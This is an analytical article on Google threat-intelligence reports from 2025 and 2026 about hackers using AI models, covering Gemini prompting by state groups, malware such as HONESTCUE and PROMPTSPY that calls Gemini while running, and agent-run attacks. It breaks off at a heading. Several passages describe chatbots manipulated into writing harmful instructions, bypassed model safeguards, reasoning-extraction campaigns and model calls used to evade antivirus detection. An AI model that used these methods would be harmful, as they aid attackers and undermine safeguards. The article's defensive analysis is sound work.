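# From AI prompts to AI agents in Google's 2026 reports on hackers

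## Google's threat reports and what they had found by the end of 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the team at Google that tracks hackers, published four reports in 2026 on how attackers use artificial intelligence. The first, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, described government-backed hackers who mostly typed questions into Gemini, Google's AI model. GTIG had seen no evidence of AI agents in real attacks. By the fourth report, on 16 November, several groups were letting agents carry out whole stages of a break-in. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that GTIG had also found a system that compared software before and after a security update to look for the flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it without a human operator.

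### Where the evidence comes from

GTIG counters threats to Google's parent company Alphabet, its users and its customers, including government hackers, criminal networks, covert propaganda campaigns and attacks through software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Much of its raw material comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins for the organisations that discover them. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 11 May 2026 lists Mandiant's cases, Gemini and GTIG's own research as its sources. That research includes analysing malware, reading criminal forums and occasionally finding a server that an attacker left unsecured.

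Gemini runs on Google's computers, so GTIG can see what suspected hackers ask it. In 2025 the Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros pasted a script into Gemini to get help with it, and the script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. But a Gemini account alone seldom shows whether a hacker used an answer or whether it worked, so GTIG has to look for that evidence elsewhere. It found such evidence for UNC6418, a group it has not tied to any country. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards GTIG saw it send phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) to all the same accounts. Google reported in February 2026 that it was finding more such links than before. GTIG cannot tell from Gemini accounts what hackers do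 with another company's model, or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run in private.

In Mandiant's cases, by contrast, investigators inside a victim's network can reconstruct what the intruders did and in what order. They have more trouble establishing that AI did it, since a stolen password works the same way whether a person or an AI enters it. Unless the intruders leave prompts or agent instructions behind, investigators must infer the AI's role from speed or from the look of the code. The cases also come only from organisations that noticed a break-in and called for help.

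A malware sample shows what a program can do, including whether it contacts an AI model and what request it sends, but not how many people, if any, it has harmed. GTIG had many slightly different versions of HONESTCUE, a program that calls Gemini, all uploaded by one user to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against antivirus products. GTIG concluded from this that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. Code can also carry signs that an AI model wrote it. In May 2026, GTIG claimed with "high confidence" that AI had written an attack on an unknown flaw, based on the code's style and content rather than a log of the model's use.

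GTIG also follows English- and Russian-language forums where criminals advertise AI tools. The adverts are decent evidence of demand, but they don't reliably show what the tools can do. For example, the sellers of a service called Xanthorox claimed to have their own model, but GTIG found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed.

Exposed servers are another source of evidence. The main case in the November 2026 report came from one that held the attack software, a configuration file with comments in Russian, and data stolen from victims. This is very direct evidence about that operator, but it doesn't show how many others run something similar.

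Outsiders can check little of this, because Google chooses which prompts, samples and cases to publish. Google also sells defenses against such attacks. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which Google published on the same day as the November report, promotes its AI Threat Defense product alongside the findings. Neither point is a reason to think the cases are false, but independent confirmation is useful, and there is some for the largest claim of the year. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents involving agent software by November. A "first" in these reports is the first that GTIG saw, which limits their use as evidence of how fast attackers adopted agents.

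### Who the groups are and how an attack runs

Hackers rarely identify themselves, so security companies label them. In GTIG's reports, the established groups, most of which work for a state, have labels made up of APT, for "advanced persistent threat", and a number, such as APT28 (Russian), APT41 (Chinese) and APT42 (Iranian). GTIG uses UNC for clusters of activity it has not fully classified, but it may still link them to a country. It attributes both UNC1069 and UNC4899 to North Korea, for example. When the link is less certain, GTIG uses phrases such as "suspected China-nexus" actor.

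The same group often has several names. APT28 is also called FROZENLAKE, UNC1069 is also called MASAN, and TEMP.Zagros is better known outside Google as Muddy Water. Malware can have several names too. GTIG calls one program PROMPTSTEAL, while CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG. A reader who compares press accounts can easily count one case twice.

Most break-ins go through similar stages. The attackers start with reconnaissance, learning who works at the target and what software it runs. Next they get into a machine or account, often through a phishing email, a stolen password or a flaw in a program that faces the internet. The first machine rarely holds what they want, so they move through the network from one computer to another, collecting more passwords on the way. They also keep a connection open to their own server, which they use to send commands.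 Finally they copy out the data. Criminals may then encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom.

One case in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, covers all of these stages. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to research its targets and phishing techniques. It asked for advice on moving through a network, and for help with its command channel and with getting data out. The group also used Gemini to work with unfamiliar systems, including cloud services and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. It had obtained temporary access tokens for Amazon's cloud and asked Gemini how to use them.

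### What counts as an agent

In the Chinese case, the hacker asked the AI model questions, read its answers, and decided what to do with them. This can save time, but the hacker still does the hacking, and the work stops whenever the hacker takes a break.

Malware can also call a model by itself. The programmer writes a request into the program. Once the program is running on a victim's computer, it sends the request to a model over the internet, receives code in return and runs it, usually without anyone reading it first. This is more automatic than a chat, but the programmer has already decided what to ask for and when, and the model only supplies the code.

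A hacker using an AI agent gives a language model a goal and some tools, such as a network scanner and a way to run commands, and lets the model choose the steps. The model uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to try next, until it succeeds or has nothing left to try. If a password fails, the agent can look for another way in, even if nobody foresaw the failure. In its February 2026 report, Google described agentic AI as systems that make independent decisions and carry out many steps "without constant human oversight". Under this description, a person may still choose the target, approve risky steps or restart a stuck agent, and attacks described as agent-run differ a good deal in how much people do. Software called a multi-agent framework can also divide a task among several agents.

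Calling a tool an "agent" doesn't show that it can run an attack on its own. In 2025 the Iranian group APT42 tried to use Gemini to build what it called a "Data Processing Agent". The tool turned requests in ordinary language into database queries over sensitive personal data, for instance to find the owner of a phone number or track someone's travels. A person set each question, and on GTIG's description the tool was closer to a search engine than to an agent that runs an attack.

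### January 2025: faster work, no new abilities

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), published on 29 January, was GTIG's first full account of how hackers used Gemini. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used the model, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, and Google's report covered those from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia separately. The main uses listed in SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) were fairly mundane: reconnaissance, research into software flaws and writing content.

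Google's *AI risk and resilience*, which later reviewed these findings, describes AI's role in early 2025 as a "productivity multiplier". Hackers used models to fix their code and draft phishing messages in several languages, but gained no new means of attack. Their attempts to get past the models' safeguards were basic, relied on publicly available prompts, and largely failed.

The study centred on Gemini, so its negative result shows only that these groups got nothing new out of Gemini as it stood in 2024. A group that had done better with another model would hardly have appeared in the data. GTIG still used the finding as a baseline, and in later reports it repeatedly judged whether a given case went beyond "productivity".

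### November 2025: malware that calls a model

Just over nine months later, GTIG wrote in its November 2025 report that attackers were now deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware "in active operations". The claim rests mainly on two programs, one of which was much further along than the other.

GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that puts malicious code on a computer, and it runs a decoy installer so that the user sees nothing odd. Unusually, it has a module, named "Thinking Robot" by its author, that periodically requests new code from Gemini for avoiding antivirus software. Many antivirus products detect malware by fixed patterns in its code, so a program that keeps rewriting itself would be hard to catch that way. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. PROMPTFLUX could also try to copy itself onto removable drives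 and shared network folders.

GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not, in its current state, compromise a victim's device or network. In the samples GTIG examined, the developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, though the program still logged Gemini's replies. Other features were unfinished, and the program limited its calls to Gemini. GTIG could not identify the developer, but the file names suggested a financial motive. The design also had an obvious weakness, because it depended on a service run by the company that was hunting it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

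GTIG identified PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, when the Russian government-backed group APT28 was using it against Ukraine. It was the first malware GTIG had seen query a language model in live operations. APT28 disguised the program as an image generator. While the user generated images, the program sent requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents from certain folders. PROMPTSTEAL ran these commands without any check and sent the results to a server that the attackers controlled. GTIG thinks APT28 probably used stolen access tokens to reach the model.

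The evidence for this sighting is strong, since GTIG had the code and CERT-UA had reported the same malware. It is less clear what APT28 gained from using a model. The commands were routine, and a programmer could have written them into the program directly, as developers of this kind of malware have always done. Fetching them from a model may make the program harder to recognise, because the commands are not in the file, but GTIG published no figures on how often that worked or how many computers the program reached. Newer samples had extra disguises and a different way of communicating with the attackers, so APT28 at least thought the tool was worth improving. Neither program was an agent, because the developers had decided beforehand what the model should produce.

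GTIG listed three more programs with some AI component in the same report, and it classed two of the five, PROMPTFLUX and a trial piece of ransomware, as experimental. In the full report, Google described attackers as "deploying" the new malware, but in a short summary issued the same day, it described them as "experimenting" with new AI-enabled operations (Google, 2025). Both descriptions fit the evidence if the first refers to PROMPTSTEAL and the second to PROMPTFLUX. In most of the report's other cases, hackers asked Gemini for translations, code and advice, as they had before. GTIG repeatedly described these cases as productivity gains like those it had found in January.

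Two of Google's accounts of the end of 2025 are harder to reconcile. *AI risk and resilience* describes a move during 2025 towards "highly autonomous and adaptive attacks". Yet the February 2026 report, which covers the last three months of 2025, found interest in agents but no evidence of their use in the wild, and no breakthrough capabilities among state hackers. The February report is the better starting point for 2026 because it states what GTIG looked for and did not find.

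### The four reports of 2026

GTIG did not define the period each report covered in a consistent way. In February it named a calendar quarter, but in May and in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September it referred only to the time since the previous report. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* dates the agent activity in the September report to the second quarter of 2026, which began in April, so some of it may predate the May report. The table's period for Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November is the one Markovic gives for that report's main finding.

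| Published in 2026 | Title, after "GTIG AI Threat Tracker" | Stated observation period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use | Final quarter of 2025 |
| 11 May | Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access | Since the February report |
| 8 September | From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI | Since the May report |
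| 16 November | Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold | "The past quarter", according to Markovic |

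## February 2026: state hackers prompting Gemini

In its report of 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) called language models "essential tools" for state hackers, who used them for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. GTIG reported "direct and indirect links" between this use and real attacks in the last quarter of 2025. But it described how seven groups used Gemini, and mentioned a later attack by only two of them, UNC6418 and Temp.HEX.

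### Prompts followed by an attack

UNC6418 looked up accounts with Gemini and then phished all of them, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Such a complete match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Google did not say how many accounts there were or whether anyone fell for the messages. It is also unclear how much Gemini helped, because the group might have found the same addresses with a search engine. ITPro's article *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* misprints the group's label as UNC6148.

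The link is looser for Temp.HEX, a group based in China. It used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and to learn about the structure and operations of separatist organisations in various countries. GTIG did not see Temp.HEX attack the people it had researched, but the group added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign shortly afterwards. The research may have guided that choice, but a group that already meant to spy on Pakistan would have researched and attacked targets there even without Gemini.

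### Prompts with no reported attack

The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to prepare to contact its targets. It gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage. It also used Gemini to search for official email addresses at particular organisations, and to research potential business partners to find a believable reason for getting in touch. Gemini also translated for the group and explained phrases from languages its members did not know well. This helps phishers because awkward grammar and cultural mistakes have long made phishing messages easier to recognise.

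Google also warned of "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over many messages before the attacker sends anything malicious. The APT42 prompts it described came earlier, when the hackers were deciding whom to impersonate and how to open the conversation. Six days after the report, GTIG's chief analyst, Hultquist (2026), wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that hackers from North Korea and Iran had gone from merely adding AI to their existing methods to using it as a "dynamic tool" that could develop the deception itself and support complex interactions. APT42's request for a persona is good evidence that hackers had models develop the deception, but neither the Iranian nor the North Korean case in the February report includes an example of a model talking to a victim.

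APT42 also used Gemini to write and debug malicious tools and to research ways of exploiting software flaws. By September, the group was using AI models to develop infrastructure for its attacks, according to Kahan (2026) in *Google*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet. It was also trying to work out how software licensing algorithms function so that it could get around companies' security systems. Kahan does not report that it succeeded.

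UNC2970, a North Korean group, mainly targets the defence industry and often poses as a corporate recruiter. It asked Gemini about major cybersecurity and defence companies, their technical jobs and the salaries. A fake recruiter needs these details because an engineer would probably notice an offer with the wrong title or an odd salary. A real recruiter or a job seeker might ask the same questions, and Google acknowledged that the activity "blurs the distinction" between professional research and reconnaissance. GTIG presumably recognised the searches as hostile because it already had reason to suspect the user.

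GTIG thinks the Chinese group APT41 was "likely" behind a set of even more ordinary prompts, which asked Gemini to fix errors in code, translate code from one programming language to another, and explain tools. Several times the user pasted in the introductory page of an open-source tool and asked Gemini to explain, with examples, what the tool was for. Google concluded that Gemini had helped the group develop and deploy malicious tools faster, but it did not name any resulting tool or say how much time the group saved.

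UNC795, also based in China, relied on Gemini more heavily. It used the model several days a week, at every stage of its attacks, to fix code, do research and develop technical capabilities for break-ins. Some of its requests triggered Gemini's safety systems, and the model refused to build the capabilities that Google's policies prohibit. UNC795 also worked on a tool that would use AI to search code for flaws, which Google took as a likely sign of interest in agents. It is unclear whether the group finished the tool, because Google wrote in one passage that the group used Gemini "to create" it and in another that hackers were "attempting to create" one.

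### People did the work between prompts

In all six cases, a person had to act on Gemini's answers. Someone at UNC6418 had to prepare the phishing messages and send them to the addresses. An APT42 operator had to adopt the suggested persona and write to the target. When UNC795's code failed, a member of the group had to ask Gemini for help and then try its fix. Google's account does not describe Gemini sending an email, logging in to a victim's computer or deciding whom to attack.

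Such help can still make a group more dangerous. A hacker who gets a usable profile of a target in minutes can prepare more approaches in a day, and one who speaks poor English can write to more people. Google wrote that groups could now move from research to active targeting faster and on a larger scale. It gave no figures for speed or scale, so it is hard to tell how much the groups gained.

The same report has better evidence of AI-assisted attacks by criminals. In November 2025, GTIG found COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a major cryptocurrency exchange to steal login details. Its developer probably built it with Lovable AI, a service that produces websites from written instructions. The kit loaded images from Lovable's site, and its code contained the kind of long explanatory messages that language models tend to write. GTIG had high confidence that some of the activity overlapped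 with UNC5356, a criminal group that phishes by text message and phone. GTIG also saw some evidence that several groups were using the kit as a service.

Another criminal campaign, which GTIG first saw in early December 2025, exploited people's trust in chatbots. The criminals got ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to write realistic instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a harmful command as the solution. They published the conversations through the chatbots' own sharing features and bought adverts that led people to them. Victims who followed the instructions installed malware themselves, in some cases a program that steals browser data, files and cryptocurrency wallets from Apple computers. GTIG had not seen anyone abuse the sharing features like this before, although persuading people to paste in a harmful command was already a well-established trick.

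### No breakthrough, and interest in agents

Google concluded that it had not yet seen state hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Criminals were also still experimenting and had made no breakthrough in developing their own AI tools. Google did not define a breakthrough, but its wording implies a very large change, so a group could become much faster without achieving one. Google could therefore call language models "essential tools" and report no breakthrough in the same summary.

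Google reported "growing interest" in agents among criminals, state groups and politically motivated hackers, who hoped to automate targeted phishing, malware development and disruptive attacks. GTIG had come across a tool called AutoGPT, advertised as able to create and maintain autonomous agents. GTIG had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild", but expected more such products to reach the criminal market. HONESTCUE, the malware that requests code from Gemini, was a different kind of experiment, because its developer had written the requests in advance.

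"These capabilities" could mean AutoGPT's or those of agents in general. The broader reading is hard to reconcile with another case in the report, in which the Chinese group APT31 tried out Hexstrike, a set of attack tools that an AI model can operate, while researching US targets. Hultquist wrote that groups such as APT31 were already using agentic capabilities to automate reconnaissance, though he too called this "experimentation". The two accounts suggest that state hackers were trying out agent tools by the end of 2025, and that GTIG had not yet seen an agent take part in a break-in.

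### Google's countermeasures

Google disabled the accounts and other assets that each of these groups had been using. Some hackers also made security mistakes that gave Google opportunities to disrupt their wider campaigns. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then used the cases to improve Gemini and its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Google said the changes enabled Gemini to refuse to help with such attacks. It did not publish tests of how often the improved model refused.

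Refusals can do little to stop UNC2970 or APT41 from learning what a defence engineer earns or how a well-known open-source tool works, because Gemini would have to turn away many ordinary users who ask the same questions. Closing accounts works better because it depends on who is asking, but a hacker can open another account or go to another company. In May, Google reported that UNC5673, a Chinese cluster with "notable overlaps" with Temp.HEX, was pooling accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing any one account would matter less.

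Hackers continued to use ordinary prompts alongside the newer methods. Google's May report said they used language models most often for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Hackers asked for the structure of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies, which would help them write to the employees with the most access. One tried to find out the exact make and model of an important target's computer, and asked the AI to find photographs of the person using it. Google noted that hackers often gather such details before an attack tailored to the device, but did not report one in this case.

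### Copying Gemini through its answers

Some of the people prompting Gemini in 2025 wanted to copy the model. They used distillation, a common technique in which a developer trains a "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation has legitimate uses, and Google offers it as a service, but its terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission.

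In one campaign, Google counted more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the senders wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English, across many kinds of task. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. The senders had already collected some answers by then, and Google did not say how useful these were.

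Google attributed this copying to private companies and researchers around the world. It had seen no direct attacks by state hackers on leading AI models. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* describes the copying as a type of corporate espionage. ITPro attributes it to state groups in one passage and to companies and researchers in another; the second attribution matches Google's findings. The copying poses little direct risk to ordinary Gemini users, though a copy could have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Hultquist expected the problem to spread from the leading laboratories to other companies that let customers use their models. By September, coordinated campaigns to copy Google's models were happening "on a regular basis", according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*.

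### Influence operations from February to September

GTIG also tracks influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shape public opinion. These changed less over the year than hacking did. In February, Google reported that operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. They asked Gemini for help with translation, code, and material such as articles and images. GTIG had not found any of the resulting content in circulation, and it saw no successful automation.

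Google repeated most of this in May, including the finding that Gemini's output had not appeared in public. But it also noticed that operators seemed to be getting better at building tools for their own work, and that more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political subjects.

The main example of the second came from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that had long made fake videos carrying news organisations' branding. The new videos combined part of a journalist's real report with a montage whose voiceover sounded like the same journalist. GTIG suspected voice cloning because the match was so close, but it did not identify the software. GTIG had found these videos by searching the open internet, whereas its evidence on Gemini came from users' prompts, so it could report a fake in circulation and still say that it had not found Gemini's output there.

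In September, Google reported that Iranian operators were having an AI model write detailed technical instructions for generating pictures of people who do not exist, including the camera angle, studio lighting and skin texture. Previously, an operator would have had to adjust these details prompt by prompt. Kahan says the pictures were for fake social media profiles in Iran's influence operations, while Gizmodo describes them as deepfakes made with Gemini to trick targets. Kahan adds that the operators told models to write as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare, and to use advanced manipulation techniques in texts that supported the Iranian government's aims.

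Having one model write the instructions for another automated a small part of the work, but people still decided what the campaign should say and which personas it needed. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google's September findings nevertheless described a shift in how influence operators, spies and criminals were using AI.

On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used fake journalists and a fake think tank to spread political messages. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill,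 a researcher at Clemson University, as saying the writing seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published it. GTIG's failure to find Gemini's output in public is therefore weak evidence about AI-written propaganda in general.

It is also easier to show that a story was published than that it changed a reader's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

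## Malware that consults an AI model while it runs

After PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL in 2025, GTIG described two more programs in 2026 that call a model on their own: HONESTCUE in February and PROMPTSPY in May. HONESTCUE got a missing piece of its code from Gemini. PROMPTSPY let Gemini choose what to do next on a phone, which made it much closer to an AI agent.

### HONESTCUE gets its missing code from Gemini

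GTIG found the HONESTCUE samples in September 2025. HONESTCUE is a downloader, a program that fetches other malware and starts it. Downloaders usually contain the code for doing this, which antivirus products look for, but HONESTCUE's developer left it out. When HONESTCUE runs, it sends Gemini a request that the developer wrote in advance, and Gemini returns the source code of a short program. HONESTCUE then uses a legitimate component of Microsoft's .NET software to compile the source code into a program the computer can run. The new program runs in the computer's memory, where it downloads and launches the actual malware.

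An antivirus product that scans HONESTCUE before it runs therefore finds no download code. The code from Gemini is never saved to disk, so investigators have less to recover. The developer stored some of the final malware on the chat service Discord's file servers. Someone watching the network sees the computer contact Google and Discord, as many computers do. Google thinks the developer probably chose this design to get past file scanning and network monitoring.

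Gemini's safeguards are of little use here because, as Google concluded, the request is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know that malware sent it. Installers and updaters also download a file and run it, and programmers often ask AI models for code that does this. The harm comes from the file, which Gemini doesn't see. As with PROMPTSTEAL, the developer could probably have written such routine code without a model, so the main benefit of using one was concealment.

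GTIG could not link HONESTCUE to any known group, and Google reported no victims. GTIG thought one person or a small group was testing an idea, partly because of who had uploaded the samples. The samples' content also supports this view. They share a consistent design that improves in small steps, and the request in one of them is only for a program that displays a greeting, which programmers often use to check that a new set-up works. The developer also tested delivery through Discord and uploaded Discord bots to VirusTotal, which GTIG took as a sign of limited skill. This is good evidence that the uploaded versions were tests, but weaker evidence that no finished version existed, since a careful developer would not have uploaded it.

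### PROMPTSPY lets Gemini choose the next action

The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY in February 2026 and called it the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running. It is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a device. It is useful only while it stays open, and both the user and the phone's operating system may close it. Many Android phones let the user prevent this by locking an app in the list of recent apps, but the gesture differs between manufacturers, so a fixed series of taps that works on one phone may not work on another.

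PROMPTSPY's developer used Gemini to solve this problem. The victim must first install the app and give it accessibility permissions, which allow an app to read the screen and tap on it. PROMPTSPY then shows a "loading" screen while it opens the list of recent apps in the background. It sends Gemini a text description of that list, including the wording and position of every button, along with the goal of locking the app. Gemini replies with an action, such as a long press, and its position on the screen. PROMPTSPY performs the action and sends back a description of the resulting screen. It keeps the earlier messages so that Gemini can follow a task over several steps. This continues until Gemini reports that the app is locked. The developer added rules to stop Gemini from reporting success too early.

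HONESTCUE's developer knew roughly what code Gemini would return and could have put it in the file. PROMPTSPY uses Gemini for something ordinary malware struggles to do, because its developer could not easily have listed the right taps for every make of phone and version of Android. Google found that it did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the company's smaller and cheaper models. Gemini also has more control in PROMPTSPY, whose next move depends on how the model interprets the screen, whereas HONESTCUE follows its developer's plan from start to finish and gets one part from outside. PROMPTSPY has a goal, a few tools and a loop, so it fits the usual description of an agent, although a very limited one.

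Google and ESET differ on how much this matters. Google presented PROMPTSPY as a leading example of a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration", in which malware acts on a device without human supervision. ESET called the AI "a relatively minor part" of the code and found it in only one feature. In ESET's analysis, PROMPTSPY's main purpose is to let a person see the victim's screen and operate the phone remotely, which doesn't need a language model. Locking the app probably comes before that person connects. PROMPTSPY also doesn't need a model to record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern, or to place invisible shapes over the "Uninstall" button so that tapping it has no effect. Victims have to restart the phone in safe mode to remove the app.

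ESET and Google also describe the instructions to Gemini differently. According to ESET, the developer hard-coded both the model and the prompt, and they cannot be changed. Google noticed that a separate part of the program adds the goal to the prompt, and inferred that the developer probably meant the same loop to serve other goals. Both can be right if the developer built a general tool and gave it a single task. Neither company describes Gemini doing anything on a phone except locking the app, so Google's description fits a possible later version better than this one.

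### Whether PROMPTSPY reached real victims

ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any device its products monitor, and said the malware might be only a proof of concept. But ESET also found signs of a real campaign. Someone in Argentina uploaded four samples to VirusTotal on 10 February 2026, and VirusTotal's records show that all four had come from a website set up to distribute them. The app, called MorganArg, opened a page that seems to have imitated the American bank Chase, and a related page was in Spanish. ESET also found another malicious app with the same name, icon and developer certificate. That app offered victims an "update", which ESET strongly suspects was meant to get them to install PROMPTSPY.

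PROMPTSPY was probably more than a laboratory sample, since a developer who only wanted to test an idea would hardly need a fake bank and a second app to lead people to it. The attackers seem to have prepared to use the malware for theft in Argentina, but whether they succeeded is unknown. Neither ESET nor Google identified anyone who had lost money or data. The websites were offline by the time ESET examined them, and the person who uploaded the samples might have been a victim, a suspicious recipient or one of the attackers.

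The attackers also had a version without AI, which ESET named VNCSpy. Three samples had appeared on VirusTotal in January, uploaded from Hong Kong. VNCSpy gave its operators full remote control of a phone even before the developers added Gemini. ESET thinks the developers probably worked in a Chinese-speaking environment.

### What Google can cut off

Like PROMPTFLUX, both programs depend on Gemini, which Google runs. Each needs an API key, which identifies the account behind its requests, and Google can disable the key or the account once it recognises the malware. Without the code from Gemini, HONESTCUE cannot download anything, so the attack stops. PROMPTSPY could no longer lock itself in the list of recent apps, but its operators could still control the phone until something closed the app.

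PROMPTSPY's developers had also prepared for losing access to Gemini. The malware gets its Gemini key from the attackers' server, and Google found that the attackers could replace both the key and the server that relays the remote control without reinstalling the malware. Disabling one key would stop the AI feature only until they supplied another. But they would need a steady supply of Gemini accounts, which Google can keep closing. A developer could avoid this by running an open-weight model on a private server. No AI company could then cut the malware off, but the developer would have to pay for the server and keep it hidden, and defenders could block it as they block other servers that control malware.

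Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTSPY. In May it found no apps containing the malware on Google Play, its official app store, and ESET says there never were any. ESET had shared its findings with Google. Play Protect, the security service on most Android phones, now blocks the known versions automatically. For HONESTCUE, Google described only its usual measures against misuse of Gemini. All of these steps follow the malware's discovery, so they protect later targets more than the first ones.

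### CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM: AI finished its work beforehand

In May, Google also described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that suspected Russian hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of filler code, which carries out no part of the attack but makes the program look like ordinary, legitimate software. GTIG concluded that a language model had written the filler. Google does not describe either program as contacting a model when it runs.

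The evidence of AI use is stronger for CANFAIL. Its code has comments that mark whole blocks as unused, which a hacker trying to disguise a program is unlikely to have written by hand. GTIG thinks the hackers probably asked a model for a lot of inactive code and left its comments in. LONGSTREAM, a downloader like HONESTCUE, has coherent but pointless blocks of code for administrative tasks. It checks in 32 places whether the computer is on daylight saving time. A model may well have written this code, but hackers had software for adding junk code long before language models, so repetition alone doesn't prove much.

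Unlike HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY, these two programs contain no request to a model that would prove the use of AI. The AI company also cannot stop them by the time of the attack, because closing the hackers' account would not affect existing copies. But the finished code is the same in every copy, so antivirus products can recognise it more easily once a copy has been found.

Google listed CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM in the same table as HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX, as malware that uses AI to avoid detection. This grouping makes sense for defenders, but a count of "AI malware" based on the table would mix two quite different uses of AI. Of the four programs that Google introduced in its February and May reports, only CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM had known targets, and both used AI in the more ordinary way. Google did not say how many organisations the hackers attacked or how often they got in.

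### How rare such malware is

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its customers' computers for 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found 12. The rest, about 97%, turned up only in sample collections and on isolated test machines. Many of these were researchers' demonstrations or companies' tests of their own defences, and others were conventional malware with the name of an AI product attached. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with a language model's help. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running.

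The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, earlier than the report's date suggests. That was before GTIG found HONESTCUE and before PROMPTSPY appeared, so the data cannot show whether either spread. They also cover only one company's customers, and the selection was broad enough to include a cryptocurrency miner that merely had "ChatGPT" in its filename. They are still decent evidence that malware that calls a model was rare until mid-2025.

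Unit 42 also concluded that AI changes how malware is written, not how it runs. That is true of CANFAIL, but HONESTCUE gets part of its code during the attack. Existing defences may still catch HONESTCUE, because many monitor what a program does, and it downloads and starts a file like any other downloader.

Some attempts to build a model into malware failed. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), a summary of earlier work by Unit 42, describes a data-stealing program that was supposed to use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The feature did not work, and the summary calls it "AI theater". Another program used a model to decide whether a computer was safe to attack before installing malware on it. The model made a real decision, but only one, whereas PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to choose a series of actions.

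GTIG's main findings later in 2026 were about AI systems that attackers ran themselves. The news site CyberInsider's account of the September report describes agents that attackers ran from servers or from a victim's cloud account. It names no new malware that calls a model from an infected device, and neither does *Google* (Mancini, 2026), an article in The Hill on the November report. The main case in November involved an AI system called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used it to run the attack themselves.

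Attackers have practical reasons to call the model from their own computers rather than from malware on a victim's computer. They can switch to another model when one company closes their account, and use the same agent against many targets. They also don't have to send each victim a program that contains their instructions to the model. ESET and GTIG learned what PROMPTSPY was doing from the instructions it contained.

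## May 2026: a zero-day exploit written with AI

HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY called an AI model while they ran. Google also described, in its report of 11 May 2026, criminals who had used AI beforehand to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the software's maker did not know about it and so had no fix. This was the first zero-day exploit GTIG had found that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The evidence that AI wrote the exploit is good, but the evidence that AI discovered the flaw is much weaker.

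### The planned attack

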